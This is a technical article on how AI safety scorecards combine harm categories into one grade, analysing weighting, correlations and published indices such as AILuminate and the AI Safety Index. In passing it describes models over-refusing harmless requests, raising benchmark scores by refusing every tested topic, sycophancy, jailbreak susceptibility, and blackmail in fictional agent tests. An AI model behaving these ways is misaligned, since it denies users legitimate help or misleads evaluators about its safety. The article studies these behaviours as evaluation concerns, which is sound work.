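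Suppose a scorecard gives equal weights to standardised scores for hate, harassment and answering harmless requests. The hate and harassment scores have a correlation of 0.9, and each has a correlation of −0.5 with the score for answering harmless requests, because cautious systems refuse more requests of every kind.

| | Hate | Harassment | Answering harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal weight | 33% | 33% | 33% |
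| Covariance with the sum of the three scores | 1 + 0.9 − 0.5 = 1.4 | 0.9 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.4 | −0.5 − 0.5 + 1 = 0 |
| Effective weight | 50% | 50% | 0% |

An effective weight of zero means that a system's score on harmless requests, taken alone, doesn't help predict its total with a straight line. The category still matters, because a system that answers more harmless requests gets a higher total if its other scores stay the same. Dropping the category would also change the ranking, since the totals with and without it have a correlation of only 0.86.

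*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) estimated the abilities of 134 language models on eight safety benchmarks. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which test whether models refuse harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. Both correlated negatively, between −0.77 and −0.67, with OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether models answer requests that only look harmful. If a tester standardised these three abilities and added them with equal weights, and the two negative correlations were −0.77 and −0.67, the refusal benchmarks would have effective weights of about 59% and 64%, and OR-Bench-Hard would have about −23%. Models that are better at answering harmless requests would tend to get lower totals, even though that ability has a positive declared weight.

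### The correlation ratio

Negative values are one reason why Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, rejected the effective weight as a measure of importance. A negative number cannot be a portion of the variance, they argue, and covariances capture only straight-line relations. They prefer a measure that the statistician Karl Pearson introduced in 1905, the correlation ratio:

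$$\eta_i^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\bigl(\mathrm{E}[S \mid x_i]\bigr)}{\mathrm{Var}(S)}$$

To measure the influence of category $i$, a statistician predicts each system's total from its score in that category, allowing the relation to curve, and divides the variance of the predictions by the variance of the totals. This ratio is the fraction by which the variance of the totals would fall, on average, among systems with the same score in the category. If the relation is a straight line, the ratio equals the squared correlation between the category score and the total.

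The two measures can differ a lot for the same index. In an example from the paper, a university dean gives equal weights to standardised scores for publications, teaching and administration. Teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and are uncorrelated with publications. The correlation ratios are 0.23 for publications and 0.66 for each of the other two, so by this measure teaching counts almost three times as much as publications. But teaching counts only 1.7 times as much by effective weight, which is 23% for publications and 39% for each of the other two. The correlation ratios add up to more than 1 because the variation that teaching and administration share is counted for both.

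Paruolo and his co-authors calculated correlation ratios for six published indices of countries and universities. For each index, they divided every declared weight by the largest one and every correlation ratio by that of the component with the largest weight. They then recorded the biggest gap between a component's two results.

| Index | Declared weights | Correlation ratios | Biggest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
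| Human Development Index, 2009 | 0.11 to 0.33 | 0.78 to 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Human Development Index, 2010 | three equal | 0.84 to 0.90 | 0.07 |
| Shanghai university ranking, 2008 | 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.65 to 0.88 | 0.36 |
| Times Higher Education ranking, 2008 | 0.05 to 0.40 | 0.12 to 0.81 | 0.42 |
| Index of African Governance | five equal | 0.50 to 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Sustainable Society Index | 1/7 to 2/7 | 0.04 to 0.64 | 0.91 |

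In the 2009 Human Development Index, school enrolment had a third of the weight of income per head, but their correlation ratios were 0.81 and 0.84. The four components were so strongly correlated that ranking the countries by any one of them gave much the same order. Paruolo and colleagues remark that in such cases the weights are "little more than cosmetic". The Sustainable Society Index gave equal weights to two components, sustainable use of resources and "sustainable world", but their correlation ratios were 0.64 and 0.06. Some of the index's components had strong negative correlations, as low as −0.62.

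The gaps partly reflect how the researchers defined them. Variance depends on the square of a weight, so if the components are standardised and uncorrelated, a component with twice the weight of another has four times its correlation ratio. An index with weights of 2 and 1 would therefore show a gap of 0.25 even without correlations. The estimates also depend on how much the statistician lets the prediction curve bend, especially when there are few data points. For the Index of African Governance, which covers about 50 countries, the gap could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.57.

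### Choosing weights to match the declared importance

Changing the weights can make the influence of the categories match the declared weights, but some of the new weights may have to be negative. Paruolo and colleagues tried this on five of the indices, using squared correlations to measure influence. For any target, exactly one set of weights that sum to 1 works, and for four of the five indices that set included negative weights. Only the Sustainable Society Index had a solution with positive weights, which required raising the weight on "sustainable world" from 0.29 to 0.41 and cutting the weight on use of resources to 0.16.

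An example with two categories shows why positive weights can fail. Suppose privacy and hate scores have a correlation of 0.9 and a tester wants privacy to be twice as important. Even if the tester gives hate a weight of zero, so that the total is the privacy score, the squared correlation with the total is 1 for privacy and 0.81 for hate. Making hate's squared correlation half of privacy's requires a negative weight on hate, which would reward systems for producing more hate speech.

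Correlations can prevent a tester from achieving the declared importance when it is measured by squared correlations, but not when it is measured by effective weights, which are shares of the variance. Investors solve the same equations when they want each asset to account for a chosen share of a portfolio's risk. *Asset and Factor Risk Budgeting* (2023) cites a theorem that, for any list of positive shares, exactly one set of positive weights achieves it. *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) proves the case of equal shares, provided that no combination of the assets is free of risk. In the example with privacy and hate, weights of 0.66 and 0.34 on the standardised scores make the effective weights two thirds and one third.

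A proposal from May 2026 runs into this difference. Beauducel and Kock (2026), in *Purely analytic composites*, offer a formula meant to make each category's contribution to the variance match its declared weight. If $R$ is the table of correlations between the standardised categories and $W$ lists the desired relative correlations with the total, the weights are proportional to

$$R^{-1}W$$

In their simulations with five indicators, the squared correlations matched the targets however uneven the correlations between indicators were.

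For the scorecard with hate, harassment and harmless requests, equal targets lead to weights of about 0.25, 0.25 and 0.49. Each category then has a correlation of about 0.49 with the total. But the effective weights are 25%, 25% and 49%, because effective weights equal nominal weights when every category has the same covariance with the total. Equal effective weights would require nominal weights of about 0.27, 0.27 and 0.45. Beauducel and Kock use "contribution" to mean the squared correlation. They suggest using their method to control how much risk each asset adds to an investment fund, but risk contributions in finance are usually shares of the variance, which the method doesn't equalise.

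The method can also produce negative weights. Suppose privacy has a correlation of 0.8 with both self-harm and extremism, which have a correlation of 0.4 with each other. Equal targets then give weights of −1 for privacy and 1 for each of the others. All three categories have the same correlation with the total, 0.77, as intended, but the total can't be called a safety score because a developer who improves privacy and changes nothing else gets a lower score. The weights also depend on which systems the tester includes, since adding one system can change all the correlations.

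### Should influence match the weights?

A scorecard's designer could reply that the weights are exchange rates between harms, as Paruolo and colleagues also point out, and were never meant to equalise influence. Equal weights are then right if privacy and hate failures are equally common in use and equally harmful. If the tested systems differ much more on privacy than on hate, privacy will dominate the ranking, and it should, because the choice of system affects the number of privacy failures more than the number of hate failures. Raising the weight on hate until both categories had equal influence would exaggerate the harm of each hate failure.

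This reply is good when the designer chose the weights by comparing harms. It is weaker when equal weights were the default, or when experts divided 100 points according to "importance" without considering how much the systems vary. In either case, publishing the effective weights beside the nominal ones takes little work, since anyone with the table of scores can calculate the effective weights. The same calculation works for an index that grades AI companies.

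The reply also explains when adding correlated categories is double counting. Suppose hate and harassment have a correlation of 0.9 across systems. If the same responses fail in both categories and cause a single injury, the total counts that injury twice. But both failures belong in the total if they occur in different responses and harm different people. The correlation could be 0.9 in either case, so the tester has to check how many individual responses fail in both categories.

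Category names are not a reliable guide to actual influence either. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues list five of their eight benchmarks as tests of refusing harmful requests, which would give refusal five eighths of an equal-weight average. But when they used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying abilities that could explain the correlations, only three of the five grouped together. Do-Not-Answer grouped with a test of truthfulness, and AdvBench with a test about health. A single factor explained 47% of the variance between models and three factors explained 77%, so one overall safety score would have hidden much of that variance.

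Categories can also correlate because of how testers grade them. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for their main analysis. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently, and some correlations for refusal, bias and safety detection were negative. A shared scoring format predicted the correlation between two benchmarks better than a shared concept did (coefficients of 0.28 and 0.14). Benchmarks that used a language model as the judge were especially similar to each other. A tester who merges categories based on correlations alone might therefore combine tests that share a judge but measure different harms.

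### Correlation across systems and trade-offs within one

As the example of two tunable systems showed, categories can rise together across systems and still trade off within each one. Whether they rise together depends on how much the systems differ in general safety. Suppose a chatbot's privacy score is $g + t$ and its hate score is $g - t$. Here $g$ is its general level of safety, which depends on how much the developer invested, and $t$ is how far the developer tilted it toward privacy. Within any system, each point gained on privacy by changing the tilt costs a point on hate. If $g$ and $t$ are uncorrelated across systems, the correlation between the two scores is

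$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(g) - \mathrm{Var}(t)}{\mathrm{Var}(g) + \mathrm{Var}(t)}$$

With a standard deviation of 10 for the level and 5 for the tilt, the correlation is 0.6. If the level's standard deviation is 3 instead, the correlation is −0.47, even though the trade-off within each system is the same.

A negative correlation doesn't prove a trade-off. Privacy and hate scores may be negatively correlated because one developer works mainly on privacy and another mainly on hate, even though each could improve the neglected category without harming the other. Paruolo and colleagues read negative correlations between components of an index as a sign of trade-offs, such as economic performance at the environment's expense. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but it needs evidence about what happens within one country. Similarly, the negative correlation between refusing harmful requests and answering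 harmless ones doesn't prove that improving one worsens the other. OpenAI's experiment with safe completions found that helpfulness could improve without a measurable loss of overall safety.

Small samples make such readings even riskier. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared scores on two tests for AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. One score was the share of harmless recorded sessions that a model correctly judged safe, and the other was higher when the model completed less of a set of harmful tasks. The correlation across the first seven models was −0.64, which looked like a trade-off, but across 18 models it was 0.02. About a quarter of random groups of seven drawn from the 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

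### Safety scores and general capability

Besides investment, a system might score higher across many safety tests because of its general capability, such as knowledge and reasoning. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how far safety benchmarks measure capability instead of safety. They combined twelve capability benchmarks into one score for each of 26 chat models, using the weighted sum that varied most between the models. This score captured about 71% of the variance in the capability benchmarks. They then calculated its rank correlation with various safety benchmarks, all scored so that higher meant safer.

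| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to bypass refusals | −0.31 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding social stereotypes | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
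| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking dangerous knowledge | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks largely track capability. They call presenting capability gains as safety progress "safetywashing". The large negative value for WMDP follows almost automatically from its scoring, because a model loses points for answering technical questions correctly.

Capability can also distort the effective weights. Suppose a scorecard gives equal weights to four standardised categories. Three of them each correlate at 0.8 with capability and have nothing else in common, and the fourth is unrelated to capability. Those three then correlate at 0.64 with each other, and their combined effective weight is 87% instead of the nominal 75%. The effective weight of the fourth category, which may be the most informative about safety work, is 13%, down from a nominal 25%.

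*Safetywashing* includes an example of a measure that can be useful within one model but misleading across models. A model is well calibrated if, for instance, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. The Brier score, a common measure of prediction error, is the sum of a calibration error and a second term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. When a developer compares calibration methods on one model, the second term may barely change, so a better score reflects better calibration. Across chat models, though, the Brier score's correlation with accuracy was 0.96, compared with 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

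Later studies found a less consistent relation with capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests AI agents for unsafe tendencies, reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and a popular rating of general ability. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability benchmarks than to each other, though the relation was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. They did not control for general ability when comparing concepts, so it may account for some of the similarities they found.

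The correlation between safety scores and capability can depend on which metric and models are used. On the recorded-session test that Wang and colleagues used, scores that gave equal credit for recognising safe and unsafe sessions had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The share of safe sessions judged correctly had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU across the first nine models, but only 0.16 once more models were added. Resistance to jailbreaks correlated negatively with capability in 2024, but the correlation was slightly positive (0.08) across 21 models from 2024 and 2025, and 0.34 across an expanded group of 41. The studies used different jailbreaks and measures of capability, so the change of sign may not be a trend.

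Wang and colleagues also compared models from the same developer, using the six developers that had at least four models each. This removes some of the differences in company policy and investment. The correlations between capability and safety were positive for some developers and negative for others. They averaged −0.14 for avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and 0.26 for resisting jailbreaks. But models from the same developer differ in more than their emphasis on each kind of safety, so these comparisons can't isolate a trade-off either.

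## Published scorecards: how harm categories become one grade

Safety scorecards often do not state their weights, but a reader can usually work out the nominal weights from the published method and sometimes estimate the effective weights from the scores.

### AILuminate's pooled rate

AILuminate is a chatbot safety benchmark from MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops standard tests for AI systems. It covers 12 hazards, including violent crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, privacy, and hate. The safety benchmark is still at version 1.0, with public results in English and French. MLCommons has also added a draft benchmark for jailbreaks.

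*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) bases a system's grade on the percentage of its responses that violate the safety standard. A group of AI models judges whether each response does. The official test has 12,000 private prompts, which suppliers had to spread evenly over the hazards, giving about 1,000 per hazard. Because of this even spread, the overall percentage is an equal-weight average of the 12 hazard rates.

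A system earns the top grade, Excellent, if at most 0.1% of its responses are violations. The other grades depend on the ratio of its violation rate to that of a reference system. A ratio of up to 0.5 earns Very Good, one between 0.5 and 1.5 earns Good, one from 1.5 up to 3 earns Fair, and one of 3 or more earns Poor. The same bands apply to each hazard separately.

Suppose the reference system has a violation rate of 1% in every hazard, and a chatbot has a rate of 0.1% in eleven hazards and 4.5% in suicide and self-harm. With 1,000 prompts per hazard, the chatbot has one violation in each of the eleven hazards and 45 in the last, or 56 in 12,000 responses. Its pooled rate is 0.47%, less than half the reference's 1%, so its overall grade is Very Good. Its grade for suicide and self-harm is Poor, because its rate there is 4.5 times the reference's.

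MLCommons publishes the grade for each hazard, so anyone who opened the detailed results would see the Poor grade. But Ghosh and colleagues intend the single top-level grade for nontechnical people deciding whether to buy or release a system, and those people are probably the least likely to open the detailed results. Grading each system by its worst hazard would give this one an overall grade of Poor.

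In a more extreme case, a chatbot with no violations in eleven hazards could have six times the reference's violation rate in the twelfth and still be graded Very Good overall, or almost 18 times and still be graded Good.

### What the pooled rate treats as equal

Pooling also gives every violation the same weight, whatever the harm. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* defines a response as a violation if it helps someone make an indiscriminate weapon or if it gives financial advice without a disclaimer. Ghosh and colleagues list replacing the yes-or-no label with a graded scale of safety as a possible improvement.

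Weighting every violation equally also means that a drop in common violations can offset a rise in rare ones. Suppose the reference has a violation rate of 5% on specialized advice and 0.2% on child sexual exploitation. A chatbot starts with the same rates, then its rate falls to 4.5% on the first and rises to 0.7% on the second. The pooled rate is unchanged, because both changes are half a percentage point. The grade for specialized advice stays at Good, but the grade for child sexual exploitation falls from Good to Poor.

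The overall grade can also be worse than every hazard grade, which no weighted average of the grades would allow. This can happen because MLCommons sets the reference separately for each hazard and for the overall score. Each time, it takes the two best-scoring systems among those with open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, and uses the higher violation rate of the two. Suppose one of the two systems has a rate of 4% in six hazards and 1% in the other six, and the second system has the reverse. The reference is then 4% in every hazard, but only 2.5% overall. A chatbot with a rate of 4% everywhere gets a Good in all 12 hazards but a Fair overall, because its overall rate is 1.6 times the reference.

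The best argument for the pooled grade is that chance affects it less. Suppose a chatbot's true violation rate is 1% in every hazard, the same as the reference's. In 1,000 prompts for one hazard, it would usually produce 4 to 16 violations, so its grade for that hazard could be anything from Very Good to Fair. In all 12,000 prompts, it would usually produce 99 to 141 violations, and any number in that range gives a Good. The real uncertainty is larger, because some prompts are variants of each other.

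Ghosh and colleagues think the group of models that labels the responses is the biggest source of error. They designed it to miss as few violations as possible, so it wrongly flags many safe responses. They argue that these errors affect grades much less than scores, because they also raise the reference's violation rate. This is true, but false flags still pull every ratio toward 1. If the models wrongly flag 0.5% of safe responses, the chatbot with the self-harm problem has a measured rate of about 0.96% and the reference about 1.5%. The ratio rises from 0.47 to roughly 0.65, and the overall grade drops to Good.

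### One response, one hazard

AILuminate counts each violation under the hazard of the prompt that produced it. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that this can put a violation under the wrong hazard. A prompt about defamation might lead to a response that defames nobody but helps with a nonviolent crime, and the violation would still count against defamation. A response that endorses violent crime against a racial group is both violent and hateful, but AILuminate counts it under only one hazard.

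The overall grade avoids double counting because no response can count as two violations. The hazard grades are less reliable, because they show which prompts led to violations and may not show which harms the responses contained. A developer who sees a Poor grade for defamation could spend months working on defamation when the responses mostly contained a different harm.

In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, human annotators found 141 harmful responses among 1,250. The paper's rates imply that they applied 146 category labels to those 141, so at most five responses were harmful in more than one of the four categories.

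Of the responses labelled violent, 42% came from prompts that were safe in the violence category, and for hate the figure was 35%. Most of these prompts were safe in all four categories, unlike AILuminate's prompts, which all aim at some hazard. Across the categories, 44 of the 146 labels were for a harm that the prompt did not contain, and at least 32 of those came from entirely safe prompts. That leaves at most 12 cases where the prompt raised one harm and the response contained another. AILuminate might have more such cases, since its 12 hazards are narrower and include closely related ones such as violent crimes and sex-related crimes.

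### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies instead of chatbots. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The July edition covers nine companies and has 37 indicators in six domains. Most indicators concern a company's practices, such as whether it protects whistleblowers or publishes a plan for controlling very capable systems.

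Seven experts review the evidence and give each company a letter grade for each domain in their area of expertise. Each expert decides how much each indicator counts. The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages the reviewers' grades in each domain. It then averages the domain scores to get the overall score. It mentions no weights for the domains, so each presumably counts for one sixth.

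| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | F | C− | D− | F | F | D | 0.88 |
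| Alibaba Cloud | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D | 0.87 |
| xAI | D− | F | D | F | F | D | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | D− | F | F | F | D− | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D− | 0.33 |
| *Effective weight* | *19%* | *15%* | *18%* | *11%* | *20%* | *19%* | |

The last row is a calculation from the rounded letter grades, assuming equal nominal weights, and does not come from the Future of Life Institute. It applies the earlier formula for effective weights. (The percentages add up to slightly more than 100 because of rounding.)

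Existential safety, which concerns extreme risks from future systems, has the lowest effective weight, at about 11%. Six of the nine companies get an F and the best get a D+, so their scores differ little in this domain. The low weight is due entirely to this small spread, because companies that do well on existential safety also do well overall, with a correlation of 0.95 between the domain and the total. By squared correlation, the kind of measure Paruolo and colleagues prefer, existential safety looks quite influential at 0.90, and current harms has the lowest value, at 0.67.

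Changing the weight of existential safety would not change the companies' ranking on these letter grades, as long as the other five domains were weighted equally. The order would be the same if the institute dropped the domain or counted it ten times as much.

Existential safety still affects the overall grades, because reviewers judge companies against an absolute standard. Anthropic's letter grades average 2.80 (a B−) without that domain and 2.55 (a C+) with it. Effective weights measure only differences between companies, so they don't capture the effect of a domain in which every company does badly. The existential safety grades add little to a ranking of the companies, but they are probably the first grades to check when judging whether any company is safe enough.

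The rounding matters little here. For every company, the total calculated from the letter grades is lower than the published score, which suggests that the institute rounds down. If each letter is replaced with the midpoint of its range, the totals match all nine published overall scores to within about 0.1, and existential safety has an effective weight of 10%.

Small differences between companies are harder to trust. Z.ai leads Alibaba Cloud 0.88 to 0.87, although the letter grades alone would put Alibaba ahead. If five reviewers graded a domain, one of them could close that gap by raising Alibaba's grade from a C− to a C. The Future of Life Institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers cannot tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

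### Averages inside averages

Test results on specific harms enter the index through the current harms domain. Four of its nine indicators are benchmarks, and each is an average. HELM Safety, for example, averages five tests, including BBQ, which uses multiple-choice questions to detect social bias. If reviewers weighted the nine indicators equally, BBQ would make up a fifth of a ninth of a sixth of the overall score, or about 0.4%.

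The HELM Safety scores of three models show how much an average can leave out:

| Test | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (harmful requests and jailbreaks) | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| SimpleSafetyTests (plainly harmful requests) | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 0.00 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| AnthropicRedTeam (human attempts to cause harm) | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
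| XSTest (telling harmful requests from harmless ones) | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Average in the index | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

DeepSeek's model and GLM 5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, have almost the same average, but GLM is perfect on BBQ and poor on XSTest, while DeepSeek's model is weak on BBQ and strong on XSTest. The separate scores can be ambiguous too. A model loses points on XSTest both for refusing harmless requests and for helping with subtly harmful ones, so GLM's 0.46 could reflect too much caution, too little, or some of each.

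Gemini's average of 0.87 matches the mean of its scores on the four tests other than BBQ, where it scored zero. Including the zero would lower the average to 0.70, the second-lowest of the eight models with results. Random guessing on a multiple-choice test would score above zero, so the run probably failed for a technical reason, and leaving it out may be right. But the Future of Life Institute prints the zero and the average together without comment, and a reviewer who looked only at the average would not know that it left out one of the five tests.

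A missing test result can also improve a model's combined score. Another indicator, from the Center for AI Safety, averages six benchmarks on which lower scores are better. Alibaba's Qwen model has no result on one of the six, a test of AI agents' resistance to misuse. Its average over the other five is 56.3, better than the 60.2 of DeepSeek's model. If Qwen had the same result as DeepSeek's model on the missing test, its average would be 62.1 and Qwen would rank below DeepSeek's model.

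Readers can check some averages without knowing the weights, because an average with positive weights cannot fall outside the range of its parts. On AIR-Bench, a benchmark of risks drawn from laws and company policies, the index gives Gemini an average of 0.77, with scores between 0.81 and 0.85 in the four main areas. The average is below all four scores, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong or come from a different run.

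The reviewers may have corrected for some of this. xAI's model has a HELM Safety average of 0.87, well above the 0.81 of Z.ai's GLM, but xAI gets an F for current harms and Z.ai gets a C−. The reviewers cited reports that people had used xAI's Grok to produce child sexual abuse material on a large scale. A fixed formula could have let good test results offset those reports. But because the reviewers choose the weights, nobody outside the panel can reproduce a domain grade or tell how much it would have risen with better test results.

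### Weights in other scorecards

HELM Safety weights its five tests equally, regardless of size. Kaiyom and colleagues list 58,492 questions for BBQ and 100 prompts for SimpleSafetyTests, so one SimpleSafetyTests prompt counts as much as about 585 BBQ questions. This is reasonable, because if all the questions were pooled, BBQ would determine almost all of the total score.

Weighting HELM Safety's tests equally still gives its six risk categories unequal weights. Each test covers between one and five categories. If every test divides its weight equally among the categories listed for it, discrimination gets 31% of the total and violence 26%, while harassment and deception get 9% each. Kaiyom and colleagues report scores by test, and the only tests that cover harassment also cover at least three other risks, so a reader cannot see how a model did on harassment alone.

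RiskRubric, from the Cloud Security Alliance, is one of the few scorecards with a published weight for every category. It combines six pillars into a score from 0 to 100 and a letter grade. In June, Catteddu (2026) announced new weights in *RiskRubric Updates*. Security drops from 25% to 20%, reliability and privacy each drop from 20% to 16%, and safety and transparency each rise from 15% to 16%. A new pillar for AI agents that exceed their authority gets 16%, and the 5% pillar for vendor reputation is removed.

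The weight on safety hardly changes, but a one-point gain in safety now offsets a full point lost on privacy, up from three quarters of a point under the old weights. A product could therefore rise or fall in the ranking without changing. The alliance also plans to adjust the scoring to the type of service, so the same grade may mean different things for a model and for an agent.

Scores with equal nominal weights can also have very unequal influence on the total. EuroSafeAI's *Safe AI Certificate for Europe and Humanity* rates 17 models. It describes four equally weighted dimensions (human rights, democracy, historical accuracy and the avoidance of socially harmful actions) but displays three scores per model, and the total is the average of those three. The models range from 48 to 74 on one score, from 68 to 100 on another, and only from 62 to 71 on the third. The effective weights, calculated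 from the displayed scores, are 41%, 52% and 7% respectively.

*Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) used a simpler design, giving 20 models 25 prompts in each of ten domains and marking every response as a pass or a fail. Contreras's company, Aymara, makes software for safety testing. The models' total scores ranged from 52.4% to 86.2%. The average score was 95.7% on misinformation but 24.3% on privacy and impersonation.

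### Severity and uncertainty

The scorecards differ in how they treat the severity of a failure and in how much a reader can learn about errors:

| Scorecard | Nominal weights | Severity of a failure | Detail below the total | Information on uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | Equal for 12 hazards | Pass or fail | Grade for each hazard | Estimated effect of labelling errors |
| AI Safety Index | Apparently equal for six domains; reviewers decide within domains | Reviewers decide | Grade for each domain | Reviewers' grades confidential |
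| HELM Safety | Equal for five tests | Harmfulness scores from AI judges on four tests | Score for each test | Two AI judges, averaged |
| RiskRubric (2026 update) | 20% for security, 16% for each other pillar | Depends on the indicators | Supporting indicators | Index based on the number of evaluators |
| EuroSafeAI | Equal | Depends on the evaluation | Score for each displayed dimension | Scores labelled preliminary |
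| Aymara matrix | Equal for ten domains | Pass or fail | Score for each domain | Confidence score for each pass or fail |

Marking responses as pass or fail discards information about how severe each failure is. Of the 141 harmful responses in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, annotators rated 95 as low severity, 39 as medium and 7 as high. A pass-or-fail score would therefore depend mostly on low-severity failures. A model that eliminated all seven high-severity responses but added eight low-severity ones would get a slightly worse score.

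However, a severity scale needs its own weights. The seven worst responses make up 11% of the total harm if low, medium and high count as 1, 2 and 3, but 59% if the weights are 1, 10 and 100.

None of the uncertainty information in the table is a full margin of error for the total score. RiskRubric's confidence index will count how many independent evaluators contributed to a score. More evaluators should help, but they could all miss the same problem, particularly if they use similar methods. Using two judges in HELM Safety reduces the effect of one model's quirks, but it does not correct for a test that is too easy. When Kaiyom and colleagues added automatically generated jailbreaks to HarmBench, GPT-4 Turbo's score fell from 0.898 to 0.602 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3's fell from 0.727 to 0.630, which reversed their order.

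Small samples make the category scores less reliable than the total. In the Aymara matrix, one response changes a domain score by four percentage points. A model with a true pass rate of 80% could easily score from 64% to 96% in a single domain, though its total over 250 prompts would usually be within five points of 80%.

Letter grades can make small differences look large. On EuroSafeAI's scorecard, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gets an A with 81 points and Claude Opus 4.6 gets a B with 79, while GPT-5.3 Chat also gets a B with 71.

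### Looking for trade-offs

A scorecard with one entry per system cannot show a trade-off within any of them, but some scorecards include successive models from one developer. On EuroSafeAI's scorecard, the total rises from 75 for GPT-5.4 to 76 for GPT-5.5, while one of the three displayed scores falls from 60 to 59 and another rises from 64 to 68. From GPT-5.3 Chat to GPT-5.4, the total rises from 71 to 75 while one score falls from 65 to 64. These examples are small, and a one-point change may be noise. From DeepSeek's V3.2 to V4 Pro, by contrast, the total falls from 73 to 70 as two scores fall and the third stays at 68.

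As with OpenAI's system cards, even larger changes would not establish a trade-off. Successive editions of the AI Safety Index are harder still to compare, because both the scorecard and the companies change. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute added two indicators to the current harms domain, on safety incidents and military use, so a company's grade in that domain could have fallen without any change in its models' behaviour.

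MLCommons comes closer to a controlled comparison because it tested two Mistral models, Ministral 8B and Mistral Large, each with and without a filter that moderates its output. Comparing each model's hazard grades with and without the filter would show whether the filter helped in every hazard or improved some at the expense of others. Other ways of making a model safer could have different side effects.

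The most likely drawback of such a filter is that the chatbot would refuse harmless questions. AILuminate's grades wouldn't show this, because its prompts are all designed to provoke violations. If a filter blocked every answer, the chatbot would get an Excellent in all 12 hazards. Ghosh and colleagues discourage changes that raise the score without a matching gain in safety, such as training a system to refuse all questions about the tested topics.

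## Comparisons of other rules for combining harm scores

A weighted sum allows compensation, so a large enough gain in one category can make up for a loss in another. Other rules limit or prevent compensation. They protect a system's weakest category, but they can make the score noisier or leave many systems tied.

### From the mean to the minimum

Several of these rules belong to one family, the power means. If $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the shares of safe responses in $n$ categories, the power mean is

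$$M_p = \left(\frac{x_1^p + x_2^p + \dots + x_n^p}{n}\right)^{1/p}$$

With $p = 1$ this is the ordinary mean. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, $(x_1 x_2 \cdots x_n)^{1/n}$, and with $p = -1$ it is the harmonic mean, $n / (1/x_1 + \dots + 1/x_n)$. As $p$ falls further it approaches the minimum, the score of the worst category.

Another rule measures how far a system is from a perfect score in every category:

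$$D = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{(1-x_1)^2 + \dots + (1-x_n)^2}{n}}$$

The table applies these rules to scores out of 10 on privacy and hate, so a perfect score is 10. (The harmonic mean counts as 0 when any score is 0.)

| Rule | (10, 0) | (4, 4) | (0, 10) | (9, 3) | (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 4 | 0 | 5.2 | 5 |
| Distance from ideal | 2.9 | 4 | 2.9 | 5 | 5 |
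| Harmonic mean | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Minimum | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 5 |

The first three versions come from the mathematical section, where no weighted sum selects (4, 4). Every rule in the table except the mean selects it.

The choice between (9, 3) and (5, 5) shows how much the rules differ in strictness. At (9, 3), a small gain on hate makes up for an equal loss on privacy under the mean, a loss three times as large under the geometric mean, seven times as large under the distance rule, and nine times as large under the harmonic mean. Under the minimum, the privacy score doesn't matter until it falls to the hate score.

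The arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means nearly agree when all the scores are high, as they often are in safety tests. The chatbot that did badly only on suicide and self-harm had a violation rate of 0.1% in eleven hazards and 4.5% in the twelfth. Its combined score is 0.467 percentage points short of perfect under the arithmetic mean, 0.474 under the geometric mean and 0.482 under the harmonic mean. The shortfall is 1.3 points under the distance rule and 4.5 under the minimum. A system with a 1% violation rate in every hazard is one point short under all five rules, so it ranks above the chatbot only under the distance rule and the minimum.

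The geometric mean also has to use safe shares. The geometric mean of violation rates would be zero, a perfect score, for a system that failed on half of the hate prompts and none of the privacy prompts.

### Two rules in use

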